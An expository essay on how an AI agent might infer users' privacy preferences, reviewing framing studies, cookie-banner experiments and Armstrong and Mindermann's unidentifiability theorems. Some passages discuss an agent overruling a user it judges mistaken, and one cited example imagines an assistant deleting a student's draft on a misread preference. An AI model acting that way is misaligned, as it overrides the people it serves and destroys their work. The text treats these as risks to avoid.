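An agent can look for similar variation in the terms companies already offer. If a shop stops using purchase histories to set prices, the agent can ask the user again and see whether the answer changes. Comparing answers across companies is riskier, because c may depend on who receives the data. *Taste for Privacy* (2026), a study of college students, found that people of colour were more uncomfortable than others sharing information with police, employers and financial institutions. A user who shares their income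 with a shop but not with a bank may distrust banks, or may expect the bank to use the figure against them.

It would often be simpler to ask the user. The question "Would you share this if the shop couldn't use it to change your prices?" distinguishes the two users in the table, provided they can predict their own reactions. The agent could also ask what the user thinks might happen and how likely it is, which would help it recognize a mistaken fear.

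In *Using the Dual-Privacy Framework to Understand Consumers' Perceived Privacy Violations*, Jerath and Miller (2024) described different forms of online advertising to 1,751 Americans, one form to each person, and asked how much it violated their privacy on a scale from 1 to 7. Adverts based on tracking across websites scored 5.2. Keeping the data on the person's own device reduced this only to about 4.6, while adverts based solely on the current page scored 2.7. In a repeat of the study, participants also explained their scores. Software sorted the words they used into two topics, one about data leaving the device and the other about tracking and targeted adverts. These topics resemble the intrinsic and instrumental motives, although Jerath and Miller had told the software to find exactly two.

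Like the answers in Krause and Horvitz's survey, these are opinions about imagined situations. Another 250 people read about a company that tracked them but showed no adverts, and they gave it 5.9, the highest score of any scenario. Jerath and Miller suspect that people wondered what the company was doing with their data because no adverts explained the tracking. An agent that asks a user to imagine a disclosure without its usual consequence should therefore explain what the company would do with the data instead.

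## Gift cards and Facebook data: valuations that change with the question

Lin put a dollar value on people's dislike of disclosure, but the value depended on whether the boxes on the screen started out empty or ticked. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) had studied this kind of problem in a field experiment. They offered shoppers the same two gift cards and varied only how they set up the choice.

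### The same two cards, four ways

Over three weekend days, research assistants offered women entering two clothing shops near Pittsburgh a gift card for filling in a short survey about spending. One type of card held $10 and was anonymous. The other held $12, but the researchers would link the shopper's name to whatever she bought with it. Taking the $10 card meant giving up $2 to keep her purchases private.

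The study randomly assigned 349 shoppers to five groups. Shoppers in two groups received one of the cards and could swap it for the other, which lay in a bin within arm's reach. Shoppers in two other groups started with neither card and read a sheet describing both, with one or the other listed first.

| Starting point | Chose anonymous $10 | Chose tracked $12 | Share choosing anonymity | b times the reward gap |
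|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held the anonymous card | 37 | 34 | 52.1% | +0.08 |
| Held neither, anonymous card first | 35 | 48 | 42.2% | −0.32 |
| Held neither, tracked card first | 16 | 44 | 26.7% | −1.01 |
| Held the tracked card | 6 | 56 | 9.7% | −2.23 |

The fifth group chose between a tracked $10 card and an anonymous $12 card, and 95.7% took the anonymous one. This shows that the shoppers were paying attention, but it is little evidence of how much they valued privacy, because the extra $2 was reason enough to choose that card.

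If a shopper's reward depends only on what she ends up with, she takes the anonymous card when R($10, anonymous) is greater than R($12, tracked), regardless of which card she held first. Shoppers value anonymity differently, but random assignment gives each group a similar mix, so the share choosing anonymity should be the same in every row, apart from chance. The difference between the two groups that started with a card was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The effect of the order was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.056).

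The usual name for this pattern is the *endowment effect*, a tendency to value something more because one already has it. In standard economics, people may also ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, because owning it makes them slightly richer. That can't explain this result, since both groups chose between the same two final combinations of money and privacy.

The last column of the table gives the difference in utility between the anonymous and tracked cards that a logit model would infer from each group's choices. Shoppers who held the anonymous card look almost indifferent, while those who held the tracked card seem to strongly prefer the money. An agent that pooled the two groups would infer a difference of −0.74 and predict that 32% choose anonymity, which is wrong for both groups.

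Acquisti and colleagues also converted the shares into dollar values. They assumed that anonymity was worth $2 to everyone who gave up the money for it and nothing to everyone else. The average value is then $1.04 for shoppers who held the anonymous card and $0.19 for those who held the tracked one, a ratio of about 5.5, compared with about 2.9 in studies of ordinary goods. But the ratio depends heavily on the assumed value of zero, so the shares are better evidence than the dollar values. If anonymity was worth $1 to the shoppers who took the money, the averages are $1.52 and $1.10, and the ratio is only 1.4.

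### Naming a price for Facebook data

The gift card study tested a single price. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2025), Lin and Strulov-Shlain instead asked 5,028 American Facebook users what payment they would accept for sharing five kinds of data, including their posts, likes and lists of friends, with researchers and advertisers.

For each kind of data, participants answered yes or no to each price on a list, then typed in an exact figure. There was a 2% chance that one of a participant's answers would count. If so, a computer drew a random offer between $0 and $95, and the sale went ahead at that price if the offer at least matched the participant's figure. Participants couldn't gain by exaggerating because their figure determined whether a sale happened but not the price.

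Lin and Strulov-Shlain varied two frames. The form pre-selected "yes" at every price (an opt-out default), pre-selected "no" (opt-in), or left both blank. Separately, the price list ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100, a range meant as an anchor. Participants could type any figure and knew that the list did not affect the offers.

The opt-out default lowered valuations by 22% compared with opt-in, and the lower price list lowered them by 37% compared with the higher one. In dollars, the differences were about $5 and $16, and the average valuation was $54. Relative to that average, the dollar differences look smaller than the percentages, probably because the main analysis used logarithms, in which a fall from $10 to $5 counts as much as a fall from $80 to $40.

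The frames had the largest effect on people who were younger, poorer or less educated, and on those who often clicked on adverts. On average, these people also valued their data less. An agent that learned from records collected under an opt-out default would therefore underestimate everyone's opt-in price, and its error would be largest for these users.

Adding a standard percentage to every answer wouldn't fix this. In a 2023 draft, Lin and Strulov-Shlain reported that the lower price list increased the share of extremely high valuations, such as refusing to sell at any price, from 15.5% to 21.2%. They suspect a backlash against low offers. The form may also have contributed, because only people who had turned down every price on the list were given the option of refusing any price. Someone who wants $70 would turn down every price on the lower list but accept some on the higher one.

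### Does any one person contradict themselves?

In both experiments, each person saw only one version of the choice. The results show that a population's answers depend on the frame, but neither experiment tested whether the same person would answer differently under another frame.

If 52.1% of shoppers would choose anonymity when they start with the anonymous gift card, and 9.7% when they start with the tracked one, then between 42.4% and 61.8% would choose differently depending on which card they start with, ignoring sampling error. The shares don't show which shoppers these are. A woman who keeps the anonymous card may be willing to pay for anonymity, or she may keep whichever card she is given. An agent that has seen a user make only one such choice can't tell which is true of that user.

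In *When 25 Cents is too much*, Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) asked each participant both how much they would pay to keep facts such as their weight or number of past sexual partners from the rest of the group, and how much they would want for releasing them. The average price for releasing a fact was up to 105 times the average price for protecting it. These questions were hypothetical, but when participants could actually reveal their weight or quiz score for money, most did so, even for 25 cents.

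*Intransitivity of consumer preferences for privacy* (Tomaino, Wertenbroch and Walters, 2023) reports experiments with the same form as the earlier example, in which someone wants either $20 or five cinema tickets for their browsing history but would swap the tickets for $12. This person would rather keep their data than take $16, and would rather have $16 than the tickets, yet would give up the data for the tickets. No single reward function can produce this cycle, because it would have to value the data both more than the tickets and the same as the tickets.

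In INSEAD Knowledge's *Putting a Price on Private Data*, Tomaino and colleagues attribute the difference between cash and goods to uncertainty about what data is worth. The difference disappeared when they told participants that the market price for three hours of location data was $51.50. This fits their explanation, but participants may have repeated that price in both tasks, in which case their consistent answers would not reveal their own valuations.

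Lee and Weber (2025), in *Revealed Privacy Preferences*, tested most directly whether a single ranking could explain all of a person's privacy choices. Participants repeatedly traded the privacy of one kind of personal information against another. No single ranking fits if, for example, someone picks option A when B is available and later picks B when they could have had A with more privacy left over. About 63% of participants chose consistently, a rate similar to that for other goods. But only a third were consistent both in these trade-offs and in the prices they put on sharing. So a reward function may describe most people when the format of the question stays fixed, but only a minority when it changes.

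### The privacy paradox

The *privacy paradox* is the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how readily they give their data away. In an online shopping experiment that Grossklags and Acquisti describe, even people who had said they had strong privacy concerns answered most of a shopping bot's personal questions in return for discounts. Some economists have concluded from behaviour like this that people don't value privacy much.

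The gift cards weaken that inference. Someone who saw only the shoppers holding the tracked card would conclude that nine in ten don't think privacy is worth $2, while someone who saw only those holding the anonymous card would conclude that half do. Everyday life often resembles the tracked card, because many services collect data unless the user makes an effort to stop them. However, the experiment doesn't prove that people secretly value privacy highly, because the 52% depends on the frame just as much as the 10% does.

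Ignorance may also be part of the explanation. Svirsky (2018) points out that many Facebook users are angry that outside apps can see their data, yet haven't spent the thirty seconds it takes to limit this. They may care less than they say, or they may not know how much data they give away or how to change the settings. An agent that takes an unchanged setting as a sign that the user doesn't mind sharing data could therefore be wrong.

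### Where the frame belongs

Suppose a user would sell their posts for no less than $20 when "no" is pre-selected and no less than $15.60 when "yes" is. (This applies the 22% difference between groups to one person, for illustration.) If a company offers $18, whether the agent should accept on the user's behalf depends on why the two answers differ.

Perhaps the user had no price in mind until the form asked for one. Psychologists call such preferences *constructed*. Acquisti and colleagues lean toward this explanation because the harm from losing privacy is often so vague that people rely on cues. If they are right, no hidden R determines whether $18 is enough. The agent could add the default to C and predict the user's answer on either screen. But when the agent acts alone, the user sees no screen, so neither answer applies. The user may still be sure that $1 is too little and $500 is plenty,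 so R would be missing only between those amounts.

The 63% who passed Lee and Weber's test may still have valuations that change with the question. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec used the term *coherent arbitrariness* for cases where an arbitrary number influences a person's valuations, but their choices are orderly as long as that number stays fixed.

Alternatively, the user may have stable preferences that include an attachment to what they already have. Suppose losses count twice as much as gains, and gaining anonymity is worth $2 to a shopper. If she holds the anonymous card, losing anonymity counts as much as a $4 gain, so she turns down the extra $2. If she holds the tracked card, giving up $2 counts as much as a $4 gain, so she keeps it. Neither choice is a mistake. The starting point then belongs in C, because losing privacy is worse for her than never having had it.

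Shane Frederick, a marketing professor, suggested to Acquisti and colleagues that people may also ask a high price to signal that their dignity is not for sale. This would also put part of the frame in C, which already includes sale as a possible transmission principle.

Attachment explains the gift card results better than it explains the Facebook valuations. Even when "yes" is pre-selected, users don't share any data until they submit the form, and a list of prices gives them nothing to be attached to.

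The remaining possibility is that the user has a stable valuation and the frame distorts how they express it. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's model, a person has a frame-neutral valuation, v₀, but the researcher sees only f(v₀; θ), where θ is the frame. The default then belongs in the choice model and not in C. There is a right answer to the $18 offer, but the agent needs to know f to find it. The agent should refuse if the opt-in answer is accurate and accept if the opt-out answer is. Average valuations on the form with nothing pre-selected fell between those on the opt-in and opt-out forms, but this doesn't show that it was free of distortion. Lin and Strulov-Shlain accept that neither the researcher nor the consumer observes v₀, and choices alone cannot in general separate a person's values from their biases.

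If errors are to blame, better instructions might remove them. Grossklags and Acquisti discuss Plott and Zeiler's claim that the gap between buying and selling prices comes from misunderstanding, and disappears when participants get anonymity, practice, training and a real incentive to be truthful. Roth replied that the same methods produce a gap for some goods but not others. Lin and Strulov-Shlain gave their participants a practice round and real incentives, and the frames still affected their valuations. Confusion about the procedure is therefore unlikely to fully explain the effect, though people who understand the procedure perfectly could still be unsure what their posts are worth.

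### Trusting only what holds in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to judge what is better for someone without deciding between these explanations. They say a person *unambiguously* chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, whatever the frame. An observer should respect these rankings and leave other comparisons open.

For the user with two prices, an offer above $20 is good enough in both frames, and one below $15.60 is too low in both. Offers in between remain undecided, so the agent in effect learns a range for the privacy cost. An offer of $25 would leave the user between $5 and $9.40 better off, while the offer of $18 could leave them anywhere from $2 worse off to $2.40 better off. For the gift cards, the rule would leave the choice undecided for at least 42% of shoppers.

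Bernheim and Rangel proved that these unambiguous rankings never form a cycle, even if the person's choices do. They also proved that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices settles fewer comparisons.

The rule requires separating the frame from the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red if another person picks it, so colour belongs to the option. A feature of the act of choosing does not carry over in the same way. The test suits an agent because the agent decides on the user's behalf. If the agent decides alone, the pre-selected button disappears, so it is part of the frame. The company receiving the data stays the same, so it is part of C.

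The test is less clear for the shopper's first card. Bernheim and Rangel list labelling an option as the status quo as an example of a frame. But a shopper who loses anonymity she already had may feel the loss no matter who made the swap. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line in different places, and argue that their method at least lets analysts see where they disagree.

One practical difficulty for an agent using the rule is that the range covers only the frames someone has tried. Suppose the user gave both prices with the higher price list, and the lower list would reduce the $20 to $12.60. Trying the lower list would then leave every offer from $12.60 to $20 open. Another frame can only widen this range or leave it unchanged, whereas more data normally narrows an estimate.

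Noise is also a problem. A user who follows the logit model occasionally chooses every option, so a rule that requires an option never to be chosen would leave hardly any rankings. The agent would first have to estimate the user's price in each frame and then compare the estimates.

Bernheim and Rangel would let an observer narrow the range by discarding choices in which the person misperceived the options. Their example is someone who had to read part of the information in a dark room. If a user believed they had refused to share their posts when the form had recorded a "yes", the agent could reasonably discard that answer and keep the $20. But it would need evidence of a misunderstanding, not just a suspicion that opt-out defaults are unfair. Asking the user which price they stand by would not settle the matter for Bernheim and Rangel, who would treat the reply as another choice made in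 another frame.

Until it has such evidence, the agent still has to respond to the $18 offer. Withholding the posts keeps the decision open, since the user can sell them later but can't reliably get them back once they're sold. But the user loses $18 if the offer expires, and withholding amounts to choosing the opt-in default for them.

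## Why a refusal fits many combinations of reward and bias

When the price for someone's Facebook posts changes with the default, the agent has a warning that the answers may not match what the user values. It gets no such warning from a user who always gives the same answer. If a user refuses every time a recipe service asks for their health data, the obvious conclusion is that they mind sharing it.

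That conclusion assumes something about how the user makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, the process, biased or not, that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner takes R and returns a policy π. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the behaviour if p(R) = π. At least four kinds of user would refuse the recipe service every time (withholding is worth 0 to all of them):

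| User | Reward for sharing | Planner | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | −1 | Picks the better option | Withhold |
| Perverse | +1 | Picks the worse option | Share |
| Habitual | 0 | Refuses whatever the reward | Either |
| Mistaken | +1 | Picks what seems better, but thinks an advertiser is asking | Share |

In the earlier case, the agent knew the choice model but still couldn't fully determine the reward, even with unlimited answers. Here the agent doesn't know the choice model, and it can't be sure even of the reward's sign.

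### Any reward fits any behaviour

In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the given policy. A user might want to share their health data with everyone but have a planner that refuses regardless. If the agent allows for every possible planner, the user's refusals don't rule out any reward function.

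More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the agent knows the whole policy, including what the user would do in situations that never arise. Amin and Singh could narrow down the reward by changing the environment because they assumed that the person acts optimally in every environment. Without that assumption, an unknown planner could do anything in a new environment.

A Bayesian agent has the same problem, because it needs a probability for each planner to work out how likely a refusal is under a given reward. Suppose it considers only the guarded and perverse users and starts with even odds on whether sharing is worth +1 or −1. If it assumes that 95% of people pick the better option, one refusal makes it 95% sure that the user minds sharing. If it assumes 50%, it stays at 50%. A thousand more refusals would leave both figures unchanged, since both types of user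 refuse every time.

### The cost of guessing

An agent that can't identify the reward also can't guarantee low regret, which is the reward it loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that observe a distorted version of their true reward. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible for any policy.

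The theorem requires that any reward function on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1 could be the true one, and that any distortion is possible. Every reward function R then has a mirror image, 1 − R, that fits the same observations. A policy's rewards under R and 1 − R add up to the same total for every policy, so changing policy raises one by as much as it lowers the other. The agent's regrets under the two therefore add up to the difference in reward between the best and worst policies under R, and at least one of the regrets must be at least half of that difference.

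With the recipe service, the mirror images are the guarded and perverse users. If the agent shares with probability q, its regret is q when the user is guarded and 1 − q when the user is perverse, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. Deciding by a fair coin toss achieves this minimum, while always withholding has a worst-case regret of 1, the maximum possible.

This is a worst case. An agent with any view about which planners are likely would not toss a coin. If it is 95% sure that the user is guarded, withholding has an expected regret of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin.

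Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, because if any distortion is possible, the observations have no connection to the truth. They then assume that some situations are free of distortion and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. They show that even then, agents that use Bayesian reasoning about the distortion can suffer nearly the maximum regret, so a strong assumption is not enough unless it is also the right one for the problem.

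### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often deal with too many possible explanations by preferring simple ones. The perverse user seems needlessly complicated, so an agent might hope to exclude such cases by choosing the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. They then show how to construct three absurd pairs that are about as short as any:

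1. Take the shortest compatible pair and apply its planner to its reward function. This gives the policy.
2. Pair a planner that always returns this policy with a reward of 0 for everything.
3. Alternatively, give a reward of 1 to each action in the policy and 0 to all others, and pair this with a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
4. Or reverse the signs in step 3, so that the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst action.

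Each construction needs only a few lines of code, so the pair it produces is at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. For the health data, these pairs correspond to the habitual, guarded and perverse users. The guarded version seems sensible here, but it applies to all the user's choices, so if they once sold their posts because "yes" was pre-selected, it implies that they wanted to sell them.

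A second result applies to whichever explanation we would consider reasonable. Reversing the signs of both its planner and its reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely alters the length of the program. We therefore can't rely on simplicity to distinguish what the user wants from its exact opposite.

Both results require a programming language in which the conversions add at most c bits to the length of any pair, for some small c. Without this condition, someone could design a language that represents the reasonable pair as a single "0" and makes all the others very long. The size of c matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a difference of ten bits makes the shorter pair about 1,000 times as probable. The results don't establish which pair would be shorter.

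Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't show, that the reasonable pair is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that a reasonable pair must specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that centuries of effort have not produced a simple method for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.

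These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but so is the behaviour. If the shortest program that generates someone's behaviour applies their real biases to their real wishes, the absurd pairs would have to contain that program and so be slightly longer. The conjecture is therefore much less secure than the theorems. Even then, the pair with the opposite reward would be longer by only a couple of minus signs, which is a small margin for a decision about someone's health data.

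Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, an agent could explain half of the user's choices as pure habit and the other half as exactly what the user wanted.

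### What would break the ties

Some of the four users would behave differently if the agent changed the request. But interpreting the new behaviour always takes a further assumption:

| Alternative to the guarded user | What the agent could try | What it must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Make clear that the recipe service is asking, and see if the user accepts | The answer given with the correct understanding is the one that counts |
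| Habitual | Offer a benefit worth more than 1, which the guarded user would accept | Nobody minds sharing so much that they would refuse the benefit for that reason |
| Perverse | Nothing, because every possible answer also fits the opposite reward | People usually pick what is better for them |

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, meaning that they are claims about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't establish. People make them all the time when they judge that a friend wants to quit smoking or didn't mean to be rude. Since these judgements often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn purely from observing behaviour.

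Evidence about how someone reached a decision could also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. She calls either way, but the procedure behind the call would show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Similarly, a record that the user never opened the description of the recipe service would make a misunderstanding more plausible. But an observer still has to interpret each step in the procedure, which is far harder for a human brain than for a program with labelled variables.

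### Modelling particular mistakes

One reply is to list the mistakes people are known to make and infer which ones a person makes along with their reward. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for false beliefs and for the changes of mind that hyperbolic discounting causes in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

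In one test, a simulated walker ended up at a doughnut shop on two trips and at a vegetarian café on a third, after taking a longer route that avoided passing a doughnut shop. A standard model infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. The model that allowed for temptation put the probability that they prefer the café at 59%, and 54% of 50 human judges chose the café too. This agreement shows that people don't simply assume that someone most values what they choose most often. Both figures are close to even, though, and the model and the judges could both be wrong.

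For the recipe service, suppose half of users would like to share their health data with it and half would mind. Suppose also that everyone would mind advertisers having the data, and that 20% of each group wrongly think an advertiser is asking. If nobody makes any other mistake, refusals come from the 50% who mind and from another 10% who would like to share but misunderstood. After a refusal, the chance that the user would like to share is therefore one in six. The agent should still withhold the data, but it has a reason to ask again more clearly, which it would not have if its model left out users' false beliefs.

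The method can only find mistakes that its designers thought of. If the user refuses out of habit, they will refuse the clearer request too, and the agent will become certain that they mind. Attributing a choice to the wrong mistake can also be worse than assuming no mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An assistant that attributed this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

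A bias that the agent knows about can help it learn a user's preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality*, by Chan and colleagues, a rational walker avoids a hole whichever of two nearby rewards is larger, so their route reveals nothing about the rewards. An overoptimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Likewise, a user who underestimates the risk of a leak may reveal which of two risky services they would find more useful, whereas a careful user would refuse both.

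### Learning the planner where the reward is known

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it. They had to assume that the person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either the agent already knows the reward in some tasks or the person is close to optimal.

They tested this on simulated walkers in a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. A neural network learned how each walker planned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. An agent that acted on the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum on average. With the same kind of network, the agent earned 79.7% under the assumption that walkers were noisily rational, and 67.0% under the assumption that they were perfectly rational.

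The network was an imperfect planner, and in some cases its errors outweighed the benefit of learning. For walkers without random noise, even biased ones, an exact planning algorithm that assumed rationality did better than the learned planner. But the exact algorithm earned only about 9% when the walker was unbiased and noisy. Better networks would narrow the gap for walkers without noise.

The most telling result comes from the version that relied on the walker being close to optimal. Shah and colleagues built in this assumption by first training the network to imitate a rational walker. They also tried leaving that step out. These are the results for a walker who really was rational:

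| Starting point | Moves predicted correctly in new grids | Reward earned, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a rational walker | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| No such training | 72.4% | 2.6% |

Without the assumption, the network predicted the walker's behaviour better but learned almost nothing useful about the walker's reward function, as the theorem would lead us to expect. A planner and a reward function can be wrong in ways that cancel out, so accurate predictions don't show that either is right.

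To apply the method to the recipe service, the agent needs requests where it already knows what the user wants. For example, a user who has ordered a parcel presumably wants the courier to have their address. Suppose the user refuses 90% of requests like this, and 98% of requests they would clearly mind, such as a stranger asking for their bank details. A refusal is then only 1.09 times as likely when the user minds as when they don't. If the agent starts from even odds, seeing the user refuse the recipe service would raise its probability that they mind from 50% to 52%.

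The agent's knowledge of what the user wants from the courier is itself a normative assumption, though a much safer one than a guess about health data. The agent must also assume that the user treats both kinds of request in the same way, which is less safe. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different habits and biases for different tasks.

### Treating stated wishes as evidence

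The agent cannot avoid this by asking the user what they want, because speech is formally another kind of behaviour and the theorem covers it too. A thoroughly perverse user would also say the opposite of what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

But the assumption that people usually tell the truth about what they want is easy to defend, and it can be enough to change the decision. Suppose the user whose refusal left a one-in-six chance that they would like to share later says they'd be happy for the recipe service to have their health data. If 90% of people who would like to share would say this, and 10% of those who wouldn't like to share would also say it, the probability rises to 64%, and the expected reward for sharing rises from −0.67 to +0.29.

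The remark is informative because it names the recipe service, so the misunderstanding that may have caused the refusal doesn't affect it. A general statement such as "I care about my privacy" would not distinguish the four users.

### Assuming that the user learns from experience

People's choices may also improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what they like. After each action, the learner finds out how rewarding it was, but the observer sees only the actions.

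A weaker assumption is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one and copying it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most 1 unit more in total than the learner does. For example, if the learner's total shortfall is at most 100 over 10,000 choices, the observer's is at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

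The observer still can't learn the whole reward function, just as error-free answers don't reveal the size of a gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner who always takes the same action, like the user who always refuses. For the recipe service, the no-regret assumption rules out the perverse and mistaken users, who would keep losing 1 unit per refusal, but not the guarded and habitual users. The agent should withhold, but it can't tell whether a small discount would make sharing worthwhile.

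Their stronger assumption is that the learner follows the logit model with a known b and uses reward estimates that converge to the true rewards. The observer can then recover the rewards themselves, apart from an added constant. But this guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every action, and this user has never shared.

That also makes the weaker assumption hard to justify here. Someone who has never shared their health data cannot have learned what sharing is like. They have no regret only if refusing was right from the start, which is what the agent was trying to find out. The assumption is more plausible for a user who shared with several recipe services and then stopped, although they may have learned more about the recipes than about what happened to their data.

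### How much the agent has to assume

An agent may need only a weak assumption to decide what to do. If it believes that people pick the better option 60% of the time, and starts with even odds on whether sharing is worth +1 or −1, then after a refusal the expected reward of sharing is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it should withhold. To share despite the refusal, it would have to think the refusal was more likely than not a mistake, and be more confident still if the possible harm exceeded the possible benefit. The theorems rule out inferring a reward from behaviour alone, but an agent can still respect refusals on the assumption that people usually know what they want.

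A logit model can fit any rate of sharing, so a good fit to the user's answers can't confirm the assumption that the user follows one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this point to sequences of choices, provided the person takes every available action at least occasionally.

Assuming that users make mistakes is also dangerous because it gives the agent a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control from them. They acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination. In R(C, a), the agent could treat sharing after the user refuses as a different action from sharing with their permission. If the mistaken user would gain 1 from sharing but lose 1.5 from being overruled, the agent should explain who is asking and let them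 decide again.

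## Cookie banners that steer the choice

Even if people usually know what they want, an agent has to decide which of their answers to trust, because a screen can make one answer easier to give than another. Many cookie banners, for example, offer an "Accept all" button but put "Reject all" behind a settings menu. (Cookies are small files that let a website recognize a browser, to remember a shopping basket or track the person for advertisers.) In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) measured how much such designs change people's choices and estimated how much better or worse off the designs leave people.

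### Six banners

The researchers recruited Americans who use the Chrome browser and had them install an extension that showed its own consent banners. Each time a participant visited a new site, the extension picked one of six banner designs at random. The 563 people in the final sample first visited 20 assigned sites, from Facebook to an obscure weather service, and then browsed as usual for a week.

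To give the choices real consequences, the extension looked for the site's own consent form and entered the same answer there. Many American sites have no such form, so it couldn't enforce every choice.

The neutral banner listed "Cookie settings", "Accept all" and "Reject all" in the same style. The other rows of the table show changes from the neutral banner in percentage points. In each cell, the first figure is for assigned sites and the second is for ordinary browsing.

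| Banner | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65% / 61% | 24% / 14% | 8% / 22% |
| "Reject all" hidden in the menu | +8.3 / +5.4 | −17.8 / −9.4 | +3.9 / +1.9 |
| "Accept all" hidden in the menu | −46.4 / −42.7 | +19.3 / +8.6 | +23.3 / +30.2 |
| "Accept all" first | +2.0 / +3.8 | −0.7 / −0.1 | −1.0 / −4.1 |
| "Reject all" first | +0.3 / +0.4 | +1.4 / +2.0 | −1.2 / −2.3 |
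| "Accept all" first, the rest greyed out | +3.5 / +3.1 | −1.7 / −1.6 | −1.2 / −2.0 |

Hiding an option behind one extra click made a large difference, while order and colour did little.

Each person saw several designs, though never two on the same site, and 68.9% of participants varied their choice across sites at least once. Without the variation in design, the figure is 30.8%. If the lower figure counts only neutral banners, part of the gap exists because only about seven of the 42 banners each person saw were neutral, which left fewer chances to vary.

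Acceptance varied more between people than between sites, with a standard deviation over five times as large, although participants were less willing to accept on adult, political and government sites. An agent would therefore learn more from a user's own record than from other users' choices on the same site, but the differences between people include habits as well as values.

Few people used the settings menu to allow only some kinds of cookies (3% on the neutral banner). Of those who did, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and functionality, but only 7% allowed them for advertising. For these people at least, "Accept all" bundles a use of data they want with one they don't.

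### What closing a banner means

Every banner also had an X in the corner. When someone clicked it, the extension left the site's default in place, which in the United States normally means the site collects the data. People clicked the X far more often in ordinary browsing, while explicit rejections fell from 24% to 14%. An observer who counted only the rejections would conclude that people minded tracking less when they chose the sites themselves.

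At the end of the study, Farronato and colleagues asked participants what they thought the X did. Just over half (52.2%) wrongly thought that it rejected all cookies, 21.7% thought that it accepted them, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. The description of the model reverses the first two shares, but only this order fits the other results.

The researchers then counted each closed banner as the choice the person thought they were making by closing it. By this count, people intended to accept 63% of the time on assigned sites and 62% in ordinary browsing, and to reject 30% of the time in both. These figures appear to average over all six designs, so they aren't directly comparable with the 65% and 61% on the neutral banner. They do suggest that people wanted much the same thing in both phases but expressed it differently.

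This way of counting is less convincing for the banner that hid "Accept all". In ordinary browsing, people closed that banner about 52% of the time and the neutral one 22%. Because the extension assigned designs at random, most of the extra closures must come from people who would have accepted if it took a single click. Many of them presumably thought that closing meant rejecting, so this method counts them as wanting to reject, although their behaviour shows only that they didn't think accepting was worth opening a menu.

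An agent can learn more about a user's preference from knowing what the user thinks closing a cookie banner does than from seeing the user close more banners. Suppose that half of users want to share their data, and that 70% think the X rejects cookies and 30% think it accepts them, which is roughly the split among participants with a firm answer. Users close a banner 20% of the time if they think doing so gets them what they want, and 5% of the time otherwise. After one closed banner, the chance that the user wants to refuse is 62%. That chance never exceeds 70%, however many more banners the user closes, because someone who wants to share and thinks the X accepts would also close banners 20% of the time. If the agent learned that this user thinks the X rejects, a single closed banner would raise the chance to 80%.

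### A model of the steered choice

To estimate what the steering cost people, Farronato and colleagues fitted a logit model with four options. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(u), where u is its value as the person sees it at that moment. Rejecting all cookies has a value of 0, and the model estimates the rest:

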